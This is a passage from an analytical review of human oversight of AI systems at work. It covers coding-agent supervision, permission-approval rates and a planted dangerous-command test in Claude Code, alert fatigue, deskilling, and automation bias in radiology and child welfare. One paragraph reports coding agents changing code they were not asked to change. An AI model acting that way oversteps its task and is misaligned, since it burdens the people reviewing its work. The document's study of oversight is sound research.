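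Formal authority gave the developers only limited control over their agents. One used an agent that another team had set up, and said, "I don't think we choose which specific model." Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked. The developers seldom watched their agents run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Stepping in also achieved little. One developer found that redirecting an agent did not get it back on track, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

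When a developer asked an agent to fix one problem in code it had already written, the agent might change other parts too, so the developer had to review everything again. A participant in an experiment usually records an error and moves on, but at work, reporting an error can lead to another review, which gives people a reason to let small errors pass.

The interviews also show how accountability affects oversight. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions in meetings that relied on someone knowing exactly what the code did. Another, who was building a prototype for a demonstration, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Both had full authority to reject the code, but they differed in who would depend on it.

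Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues had not planned this, but developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. The 12 belonged to different teams, and the other five described similar experiences, which is mildly reassuring. But the 12 shared an employer's security rules and resources, and the sample deliberately favoured heavy users, so it can show that a practice exists but not how common it is in other companies. The interviews also took place in July and August 2025, and agents that take on longer tasks may need more watching.

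Outside software, it may be common for people to have responsibility without enough time to exercise it. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang, draws on an industry panel to describe reviewers who have the authority to overturn AI-generated reports but sometimes "let it go" because so many arrive. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures for how often this happens.

### Corrections that change nothing visible

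Even an accepted correction can seem pointless if the reviewer never sees its effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course had an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for weekly exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

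The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did the work. They disliked the repetition, which they called "boring" and "like a chore", and they could not tell whether their comments helped. The comments changed the assistant only once, in week 9, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students. The researchers then revised the assistant's instructions to keep explanations short and give less away in hints.

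In the same week, the tutors received a new interface with five additions. Their reactions came mainly from a workshop three weeks later.

| Change | What it did | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose which conversations to review, for example by length | Valued it highly; it made the work more varied |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | Valued the sense of community |
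| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Found it useful but wanted it more often |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student concerned | Used it to make more direct corrections; students could not reply |
| Save for later | Stored a conversation for another time | Discussed it little; one tutor used it to take hard cases to colleagues |
| Change to the assistant | Applied the tutors' earlier comments | Welcomed it but wanted continuing changes |

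After these changes, seven of the eight tutors reported feeling more competent, but the tutors still doubted whether their reviews mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot make up for a missing link between a reviewer's correction and the system's later behaviour. An organisation would have to create that link by acting on corrections and telling reviewers what changed.

The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One tutor noticed that they had called something a problem in one conversation but not in another. Somebody in charge has to decide what the assistant should do before anyone can say whether a tutor has missed an error.

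Eight tutors on one course are too few for statistical tests, as Faas and colleagues acknowledge. All the changes came at once, without a comparison group and as the end of term approached, so the ratings cannot show which change helped or by how much. The study also did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so we can only infer that bored reviewers may well miss more. Its strength is that it followed tutors doing their real duties for long enough that they noticed nothing was happening to their comments, which an hour-long laboratory study could not have shown.

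### Why the effects do not add up to one adjustment

The evidence does not support a single correction for "organisational context" in laboratory results, such as assuming that real staff are more careful because their jobs are at stake. Accountability for accuracy can make people check more, while a bonus for correct output has less effect as errors become rare. Staff may reject good advice if a manager can see who follows the AI, and a slow approval process may lead them to accept bad advice.

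One job can combine these pressures. The developer who had to explain every line to colleagues checked closely, but another developer in the same position might use an agent that a different team controls and have to review all the code again after each fix. Nobody can tell from the words "high accountability" which pressure will have more effect. A manager who compares a study with a workplace should therefore list blame, visibility, rewards and authority separately.

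A pressure that makes staff miss more errors is not always harmful overall. The first row below shows the clerk from the first invoice example. The other two rows use invented figures for two companies, one that makes clerks justify every amount they accept and one that makes them justify every amount they change.

| Rule | Misread amounts caught | Correct amounts wrongly changed | Wrong payments |
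|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 7 of 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Justify each acceptance | 8 of 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Justify each change | 4 of 10 | 0 | 6 |

The office with the lowest detection rate makes the fewest wrong payments, because its clerks no longer change correct amounts. But the ranking depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If missing a misread amount does twice as much damage as changing a correct one, the office with no justification rule does best, with 10 units of damage. The office that makes clerks justify changes has 12, and the one that makes them justify acceptances has 16.

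## Allowing for weeks and months of use

The tutors took weeks or months to discover that their comments were changing nothing, and several other effects of working with an AI system also take that long to appear. The habituation effect is the difference in outcome between long-time and first-time users of the same AI assistance. It can be good or bad, because at least four things can happen to someone who uses a system for months.

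The accounts clerk may stop opening the invoices after finding hundreds of amounts correct. If the system also warns of possible duplicate payments and most of the warnings are false, the clerk may start closing them unread. A clerk who hears about the system's mistakes may learn that it often misreads handwritten invoices but rarely misreads printed ones, and check the handwritten ones more closely. After a year of mostly approving amounts, the clerk may also have become worse at spotting a wrong one, even when looking for it.

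If only one of these changes happened, the pattern over time should be roughly as follows. In the row on dismissal, the outputs are warnings.

| Change | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Likely course | Work without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing acceptance | More | More | Gradual rise, with a drop after a memorable error | Unchanged |
| Growing dismissal | Fewer | Fewer | Gradual fall, steeper where false alarms are common | Unchanged |
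| Better calibration | More | Fewer | Quick change at first, then level until the system changes | Unchanged |
| Loss of skill | The same or fewer | More | Slow decline, even on outputs the person checks carefully | Worse |

A first session measures only the starting point, which is the same in every row. Measuring the overall acceptance rate again six months later would not show whether the clerk had become better or worse at catching errors. In an invented example, the clerk reviews 200 invoices in the first week, 10 of them misread, and accepts 186, of which 182 have the right amount and 4 the wrong one. Six months later, the clerk accepts 193 out of a similar 200. If 8 of those are wrong, the detection rate has fallen from 60% to 20%, but if only 3 are wrong, it has risen to 70%. Even if the total stayed at 186, the clerk might be losing skill and accepting 7 wrong amounts instead of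 4.

### Acceptance that grows with success

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before taking actions such as running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

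This decline is consistent with growing acceptance, but there are other explanations. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Unless Anthropic randomized when the command appeared, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were also working on a project that was not their own. And a decline within one session may come from tiredness or boredom, which could go away after a night's sleep. The drop from 17% to 5% therefore can't be extrapolated to estimate a figure for the third month.

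Patricia Kahr and colleagues have followed people for longer. In their experiments on repeated legal decisions, as de Jong summarises them, trust changed with the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and the timing of its errors. The effect of timing makes laboratory results harder to apply, because two experiments with the same error rate could leave people with different levels of trust if the errors came early in one and late in the other. Kahr and colleagues also studied logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system over a long period. The experts came to trust the system even though they recognised its imperfections, and their trust depended on its transparency and consistency as well as its performance.

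So trust can grow among people who know a system's faults. But the logistics study is only indirect evidence that acceptance also grows, because a planner who trusts a system may still check its plans.

Growing acceptance can also reinforce itself, because people who check less see fewer errors. A clerk who finds 7 misread amounts by opening every invoice would find only about 2 by opening a quarter of them, and might wrongly conclude that the system had improved. Laboratory studies that reveal the right answer after every case prevent this.

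Remedies for over-reliance may wear off too. In some experiments, prompting people to think before they see the AI's answer, or to reflect on it afterwards, reduces over-reliance. De Jong warns that people who repeatedly see the same prompt may learn to respond without thinking, as they do with security warnings. A company should therefore check that a prompt that works in one session still works after staff have seen it several hundred times.

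### Alerts that people stop reading

Hospitals have long used software that interrupts people with advice. Many of these systems are simpler than modern AI, but they show what happens when professionals receive thousands of warnings a year. A 2026 review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes turned them off.

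Researchers usually call this alert fatigue, but the term covers two explanations with different remedies. People may be overloaded, with too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, or they may become desensitised, so that the same alert has less effect each time. A hospital should send fewer alerts if the cause is overload, but could change how an alert looks or retire old ones if the cause is desensitisation.

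Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as those about vaccines, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%, so it could hardly fall further.

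To study overload, Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another. For each additional reminder they received per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. If clinicians accepted 20% of reminders, for example, those who received one more per visit would accept 14%, and those who received two more would accept about 10%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician had per year.

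To test for desensitisation, researchers followed six newly introduced reminders and calculated monthly acceptance rates for 46 clinicians. Acceptance did not start high and then decline, which is the pattern expected if repetition dulls the response.

These results favour overload, but less clearly than they first appear to. A repeated reminder adds to the number a clinician receives, but it is also a repeated exposure, so its effect fits either explanation. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which overload does not predict. The health centres had also used the same records system since 2003, so clinicians may already have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before a new one was introduced. In that case, responses to the new reminder would have had no initial peak to decline from. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses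 to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

Some dismissals are also sensible, as when a doctor closes a vaccine reminder because the patient has a fever. Timing also matters. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. This looks like the effort of switching tasks in the invoice example, and it would occur on the first day as much as in the second year.

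For the clerk with the duplicate-payment warnings, it makes sense to count the warnings per invoice before blaming length of use for warnings that go unread. A laboratory study that shows participants one warning at a time will overestimate how many people read the warnings in an office that shows four at once, even if all the office staff are new.

### Learning when to trust a system

Long use should also have benefits. A person who sees when an AI is right and wrong can learn how far to rely on it, which researchers call calibration. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied this in an experiment with 240 people and 7,200 trials. Each participant did ten trials in each of three tasks: grammar, travel planning and answering questions about images. In every trial they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then estimated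 from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

In 67.3% of trials, the estimate did not change. When it did, it changed by about as much as the evidence justified. Biswas and colleagues compared each change with the one given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. A slope of 1 would mean that people adjusted fully. The slope was 0.49 across all trials and 0.95 in those where the estimate changed, although selecting those trials is bound to raise the slope.

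An unchanged estimate does not prove that a person learned nothing. In the formula that Biswas and colleagues use, a person starts with an estimate *p* that carries as much weight as *S* earlier observations. After *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, the new estimate is:

(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 80% and a weight of 10. One correct answer raises the estimate to 9/11, or 82%, but a person who thinks in round numbers will still report 80%. One wrong answer lowers it to 8/11, or 73%, a change more likely to show in the number they report. Consistent with this, Biswas and colleagues found that surprising outcomes were more likely to change people's estimates.

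Under the same formula, if months of use add 50 answers, 40 of them correct, the estimate stays at 80% but its weight rises to 60. One more wrong answer then lowers it only to 48/61, or 79%. A long-standing user who hardly reacts to an error may therefore be behaving reasonably, as long as the system remains the same. If the supplier replaces the AI model, it takes many errors to outweigh the user's experience of the old one, so a newcomer would notice the change sooner.

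All of this depends on quick feedback, which the clerk rarely gets, and even good feedback may not be enough. De Jong describes research by Riedl and Bogert in which chess players used AI feedback over time, and some improved while others stagnated, depending on how they engaged with it.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without AI once it had become part of their routine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

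The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

The review lists several objections. Nobody randomised the doctors or the patients, the two periods fell at different times of year, and other things may have changed at the centres in the meantime. The patients may also have differed, which is a particular worry because doctors used the AI for only some patients in the later period. If they tended to use it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the procedures without it would have found fewer, even if every doctor was as skilled as before.

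In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each of these phases, and the study covered 5,013 in total. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

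| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Adjusted odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was detectably better or worse afterwards. The first row also shows how a change in the mix of patients can look like a change in skill. The inexperienced doctors' raw rate rose by more than four points between the first phase and the last, but the adjusted odds ratio is close to 1. Over the same period, patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer polyps, fell from 26% to 15% of these doctors' cases.

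The Norwegian trial was not randomised either, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. A modest loss of skill would fit both its results and the Polish study's, although the Norwegian results are also consistent with no loss. Among experienced doctors, the Norwegian interval excludes a fall in the odds as large as 31% but includes a fall of 20%, which is also within the Polish interval. A 20% fall in the odds would lower a doctor's rate from about 28% to 24%. This comparison is rough because the two studies measured slightly different things.

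Both studies measured how well doctors find growths on their own, a skill they need to notice any the AI misses. Neither measured how often doctors caught the AI's mistakes while it was running.

### Experienced users of a coding agent

The largest set of data on long use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people supervise Claude Code. At that time, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action, but users could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

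Users could also interrupt the agent while it worked. People with around 10 sessions did this in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. More experienced users did it in about 9% of turns.

Anthropic infers that people change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. New users approve every action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which gives this some support, because anyone who interrupts that soon was presumably watching.

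The same figures are compatible with weaker checking. Auto-approval removes a check before every action, and a few more interruptions may not replace it. Refusing a request is also an intervention, so total intervention could fall while interruptions rise. If a turn contains five requests (an invented number) and users approve 97% of them, they refuse at least one in about 14% of turns. A user who switches to auto-approval no longer makes those refusals, and a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would not make up for them.

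Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Confirming either interpretation would require knowing how many of the agent's mistakes each group missed, which the data do not include.

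It is also possible that no individual user changed. Suppose 100 people start using the agent. Twenty of them always use auto-approval and interrupt 19% of turns, and the other 80 never use it and interrupt 1.5%. Together, they auto-approve 20% of sessions and interrupt 5% of turns. By the 750th session, 18 of the first type remain but only 24 of the second, because people who dislike approving every step stop using the agent. The remaining users auto-approve 43% of sessions (18 out of 42) and interrupt 9% of turns. These invented numbers reproduce both of Anthropic's findings through drop-out alone.

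Heavy users are an unusual group. The curves include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

Changes in the work could have a similar effect. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input. These users may also give the agent longer tasks. If a user interrupts once every ten minutes on average, doubling the length of a turn nearly doubles the chance of an interruption during it, even though the user is no more watchful than before.

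The effects of experience and better models are hard to separate, because people reach their 750th session later than their 10th and may be using a newer model by then. A more reliable agent is a good reason to approve more, but it should also need fewer interruptions. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models alone therefore could not easily explain why interruptions increased with experience among users in general, but better models combined with harder tasks could.

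Some of the rise in auto-approval may also just be people finding the setting they had wanted from the start, since approving each action was the default. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team plans to a mode in which an automated check reviews each action. New users on those plans no longer start by approving each action themselves, so later data will not be comparable with the February curves.

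Even if the shift to monitoring is real, it may not occur in jobs outside software development. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. A purchasing officer who lets an agent place orders has no similar way to test them first.

### From fifteen minutes to several months

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are much more pessimistic about long use. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that good oversight requires critical thinking, knowledge of the subject and awareness of what the system is doing, and that extended use of AI weakens all three. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that because AI companies train models on human feedback, careless approvals could make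 later models worse.

The argument is that people lose both attention and ability, but the evidence for these two claims is not equally good. In the flight simulation described earlier, people who had stopped noticing failures improved once the researchers turned off the automated routine, so at least part of their problem was attention. Mitchell and colleagues also cite the interviews in which developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Those interviews took place at one point in time, so we can't tell from them whether the same developers used to check more thoroughly. The colonoscopy studies are more relevant to whether people's ability declines at work, but their results conflict.

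Experiments can establish cause more firmly, but the ones on this question are short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Each experiment lasted 10 to 15 minutes. Participants worked on a series of problems either alone or with an AI assistant that had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do unaided. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

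| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. After all exclusions, the group without AI had lost 43 of 163 people and the AI group 6 of 191, so more people who were weak at fractions stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Both differences were significant in the reading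 experiment.

There is reasonable evidence that people do somewhat worse just after losing an AI assistant, and weaker evidence that they give up more. This may not mean that their skills have eroded. The people without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many of those with AI had copied the answers. The AI users may have missed a chance to warm up without losing any ability they had before. Pay also did not depend on correct answers, so people annoyed at losing a helpful tool may not have bothered with the last three problems.

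The size of the effect in a single session does not predict the effect of months of use. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. If every 15 minutes with an AI lowered a person's performance by another 6 points, someone who started at 77% would solve nothing after just over three hours. The effect must therefore level off or wear off, but these experiments cannot show when. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether it accumulates with daily use or lasts beyond the session.

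The participants were also not overseeing the assistant, which had the correct solutions and so gave them no errors to catch. Someone who skips an unpaid fraction problem might still check an invoice carefully. The experiments are more informative about learning than about oversight. In the second, 61% of people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but they had performed about equally well beforehand.

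Mitchell and colleagues claim that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill to check it, a problem that has had less attention than deskilling. The colonoscopy studies cannot test this claim because the Polish doctors were experienced, and even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100 procedures before the AI was introduced. By contrast, a clerk hired after the invoice system was installed may never have read 100 invoices without it.

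## Checking a laboratory finding against existing field results

The colonoscopy studies were possible because hospitals had already adopted AI and kept records of what their doctors found. Other organisations keep similar records, so a manager who doubts that a laboratory finding will hold at work should look for published field results before paying for a new study. Some of these results come from events that no researcher could ethically stage, such as a software fault that showed child protection staff the wrong risk scores.

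### Finding field evidence and comparing measures

Searching for the kind of decision works better than searching for the technology. The manager of the invoice clerks needs studies of people who can accept or change a computer's entry, whether the computer runs a language model or a simple formula. Medical researchers often write about "automation bias", the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. Searching for that term finds mostly studies of over-reliance, while "algorithm aversion" finds mostly studies of under-reliance. Economists tend to write about "discretion" and "overrides". The manager should try all of these terms and look for later versions of each paper, because researchers often add data or correct an analysis.

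Two studies can seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. In an invented example, a laboratory study reports that clerks accept 60% of misread amounts, while a field study reports that clerks change 10% of all amounts and that most of the changes are mistakes. Both could describe the same clerk. Out of 1,000 invoices with 20 misread amounts, the clerk accepts 12 of the misread amounts and corrects 8, but also changes 92 amounts that were right. The laboratory study has measured over-reliance among the 20 wrong amounts, and the field study has mostly measured under-reliance among the 980 right ones.

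Before comparing two studies, the manager should find out which outputs were counted in each, how an output was judged to be wrong, and what the result was compared with.

### Mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

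| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. However, every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how often they would have misjudged the same 12 images unaided. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer, since it may be only one step from the right one.

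A smaller experiment by Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, does include a comparison without AI. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with AI and once without. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked a normal blood vessel as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The three inexperienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at these places in 63% of their ratings without AI, but in only 23% with it. For the three very experienced radiologists, the figure was 63% both times.

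False alarms can therefore sway inexperienced radiologists, although three readers per group are too few to show that experts aren't swayed. The experiment included only the AI's false alarms, not aneurysms it missed. The AI was still useful overall, since the radiologists found 97% of the aneurysms with it and 88% without it.

The best field evidence is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most examinations then went to one radiologist, and the riskiest went to two. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports results for the full trial of 105,934 women.

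| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The second row, the most recent result, matters because a programme can find more cancers at screening by picking up harmless ones. The ratio of the two rates in that row was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This showed that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse by the trial's standard, but did not show that it reduced the cancers counted in that row. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

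These results do not contradict those of Dratsch and colleagues, because MASAI's sensitivity combines two groups of cancers:

sensitivity = (share the AI flags × share of those that radiologists act on) + (share the AI misses × share of those that radiologists find anyway)

Only the last term contains the detection rate for the AI's misses. In an invented example, two clinics each see 100 cancers. At the first, the AI flags 78, and the radiologists act on 76 of those and find 4 of the 22 it missed. At the second, a weaker AI flags 60, and the radiologists act on 58 of those and find 22 of the 40 it missed. Both clinics find 80 cancers, so they have the same sensitivity, but the radiologists catch 18% of the AI's misses at the first clinic and 55% at the second.

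A low AI error rate can also hide how poorly people detect the AI's errors. If the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment kept the same accuracy on right and wrong suggestions, they would choose the right category 62% of the time with 30% of suggestions wrong, and 78% of the time with 2% wrong. Suppose they would choose correctly 70% of the time unaided, which is another invented figure. They would then do worse with AI than without it in the laboratory, and better with it in the clinic, even though they were no better at catching its errors. The prevalence effect might even have made them worse at it.

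A hospital deciding whether to introduce AI-supported screening should therefore give MASAI far more weight than the laboratory experiments. But MASAI's overall results don't show whether the hospital's radiologists would notice if the AI started missing a certain kind of tumour.

Another way to compare the two settings is to watch the same people in both. Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, had nine radiologists go to a laboratory and reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The study did not involve AI. In both settings, the measure was whether the radiologist recommended calling the woman back for more tests. The radiologists performed better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there.

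This seems to conflict with the hospital study by Evans and colleagues, in which radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. But those radiologists also flagged more of the healthy cases in the laboratory. Someone who flags more cases will miss fewer cancers, even if they are no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Gur and colleagues accounted for both missed cancers and wrongly flagged healthy cases, so the two studies may partly measure different things.

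A manager therefore cannot assume that people always do better or always do worse in the laboratory than at work. Radiologists also differed less from one another in the clinic, which suggests that experience might matter less at work than it did in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, though nine people reading without AI are weak evidence for that.

### A fault in a child welfare tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. If a child scores 18 or more for predicted risk of removal from home, the tool flags the report, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

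The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, as if part of a family's history did not exist, so workers had seen some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They investigated about 45% of reports overall, so they would have investigated many of the mistakenly flagged ones without the flag. The 57% is therefore not a rate of over-reliance, and the flag may have changed only a few of these decisions.

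Scores that were too low had even less influence. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Workers investigated reports that should have had a flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

The workers knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use. They could also look up the family's history in the county's records, where the entries that the tool had read as zeros were still correct. Many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, and the same concern applies to the clerk who has never read invoices without the AI.

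In a second, more cautious analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) point out that the fault did not affect reports at random. Reports with scores that were too low may have come from families at higher risk than their corrected scores suggested. When workers investigated these reports, the families were more likely to receive services. This supports the workers' judgement, but it also means the faulty scores were not equivalent to errors planted at random.

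The evidence on wrong flags is much thinner because the second analysis includes only 41 such reports. With that many cases, a rate near 57% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the gap between 57% and 66% could easily be chance. After adjusting for other factors, Fogliato and colleagues estimated that a wrong flag more than doubled the odds of an investigation (p = 0.02, above their threshold of 0.01). These investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services. So there may have been some over-reliance after all in the cases where disagreeing with the tool meant going to a supervisor.

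"Wrong" also has an unusual meaning in this study, where a displayed score was wrong if it differed from the one the model should have produced. That intended score could itself be a bad prediction. A wrong suggestion shown to a radiologist, by contrast, is one that differs from an expert verdict on the image. The child welfare result shows that workers could avoid being misled by a data fault when they had the correct data. It is weaker evidence about errors that arise because the model has learned the wrong pattern from correct data.

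### Child welfare decisions with working tools

Other studies show how staff use such scores when nothing has gone wrong. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. Randomly chosen teams could see a risk score, but only after an initial discussion. The researchers found just two decisions that changed because of a high score. One caseworker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." When a score surprised caseworkers, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past.

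A score can help people who do not follow it, even if they appear to under-rely on it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 4,681 families or reports in which teams could consult a similar tool for some cases and not for others. Children in the group with the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Yet the teams did not investigate more children overall, nor more of those with high scores. Their notes suggest that the tool left them more time to discuss what had recently changed in a family. A study that measured only how often the teams agreed with the tool would have missed its benefit.

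In another trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), supervisors in Northampton County saw risk scores for some of 4,752 referrals. These supervisors did act on the scores, placing more of the highest-risk children in foster care and providing more services. Later reports of maltreatment fell. This outcome is less convincing than hospital admissions, because people may be less likely to report a family whose child no longer lives at home. Still, both trials found benefits, although decisions matched the scores more closely only in this one.

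### Overrides in hiring and pretrial courts

The evidence from hiring and bail decisions is less favourable to human judgement. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Employees hired after the companies introduced the test stayed about 25% longer.

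The researchers then counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made, which is different from overriding 22% of recommendations. Suppose 10 green and 10 yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. Hiring that yellow ahead of the six remaining greens counts as six exceptions. The maximum is 50, if the manager hires five yellows and no greens. The exception rate is therefore 12%, although one in five of the people hired was yellow.

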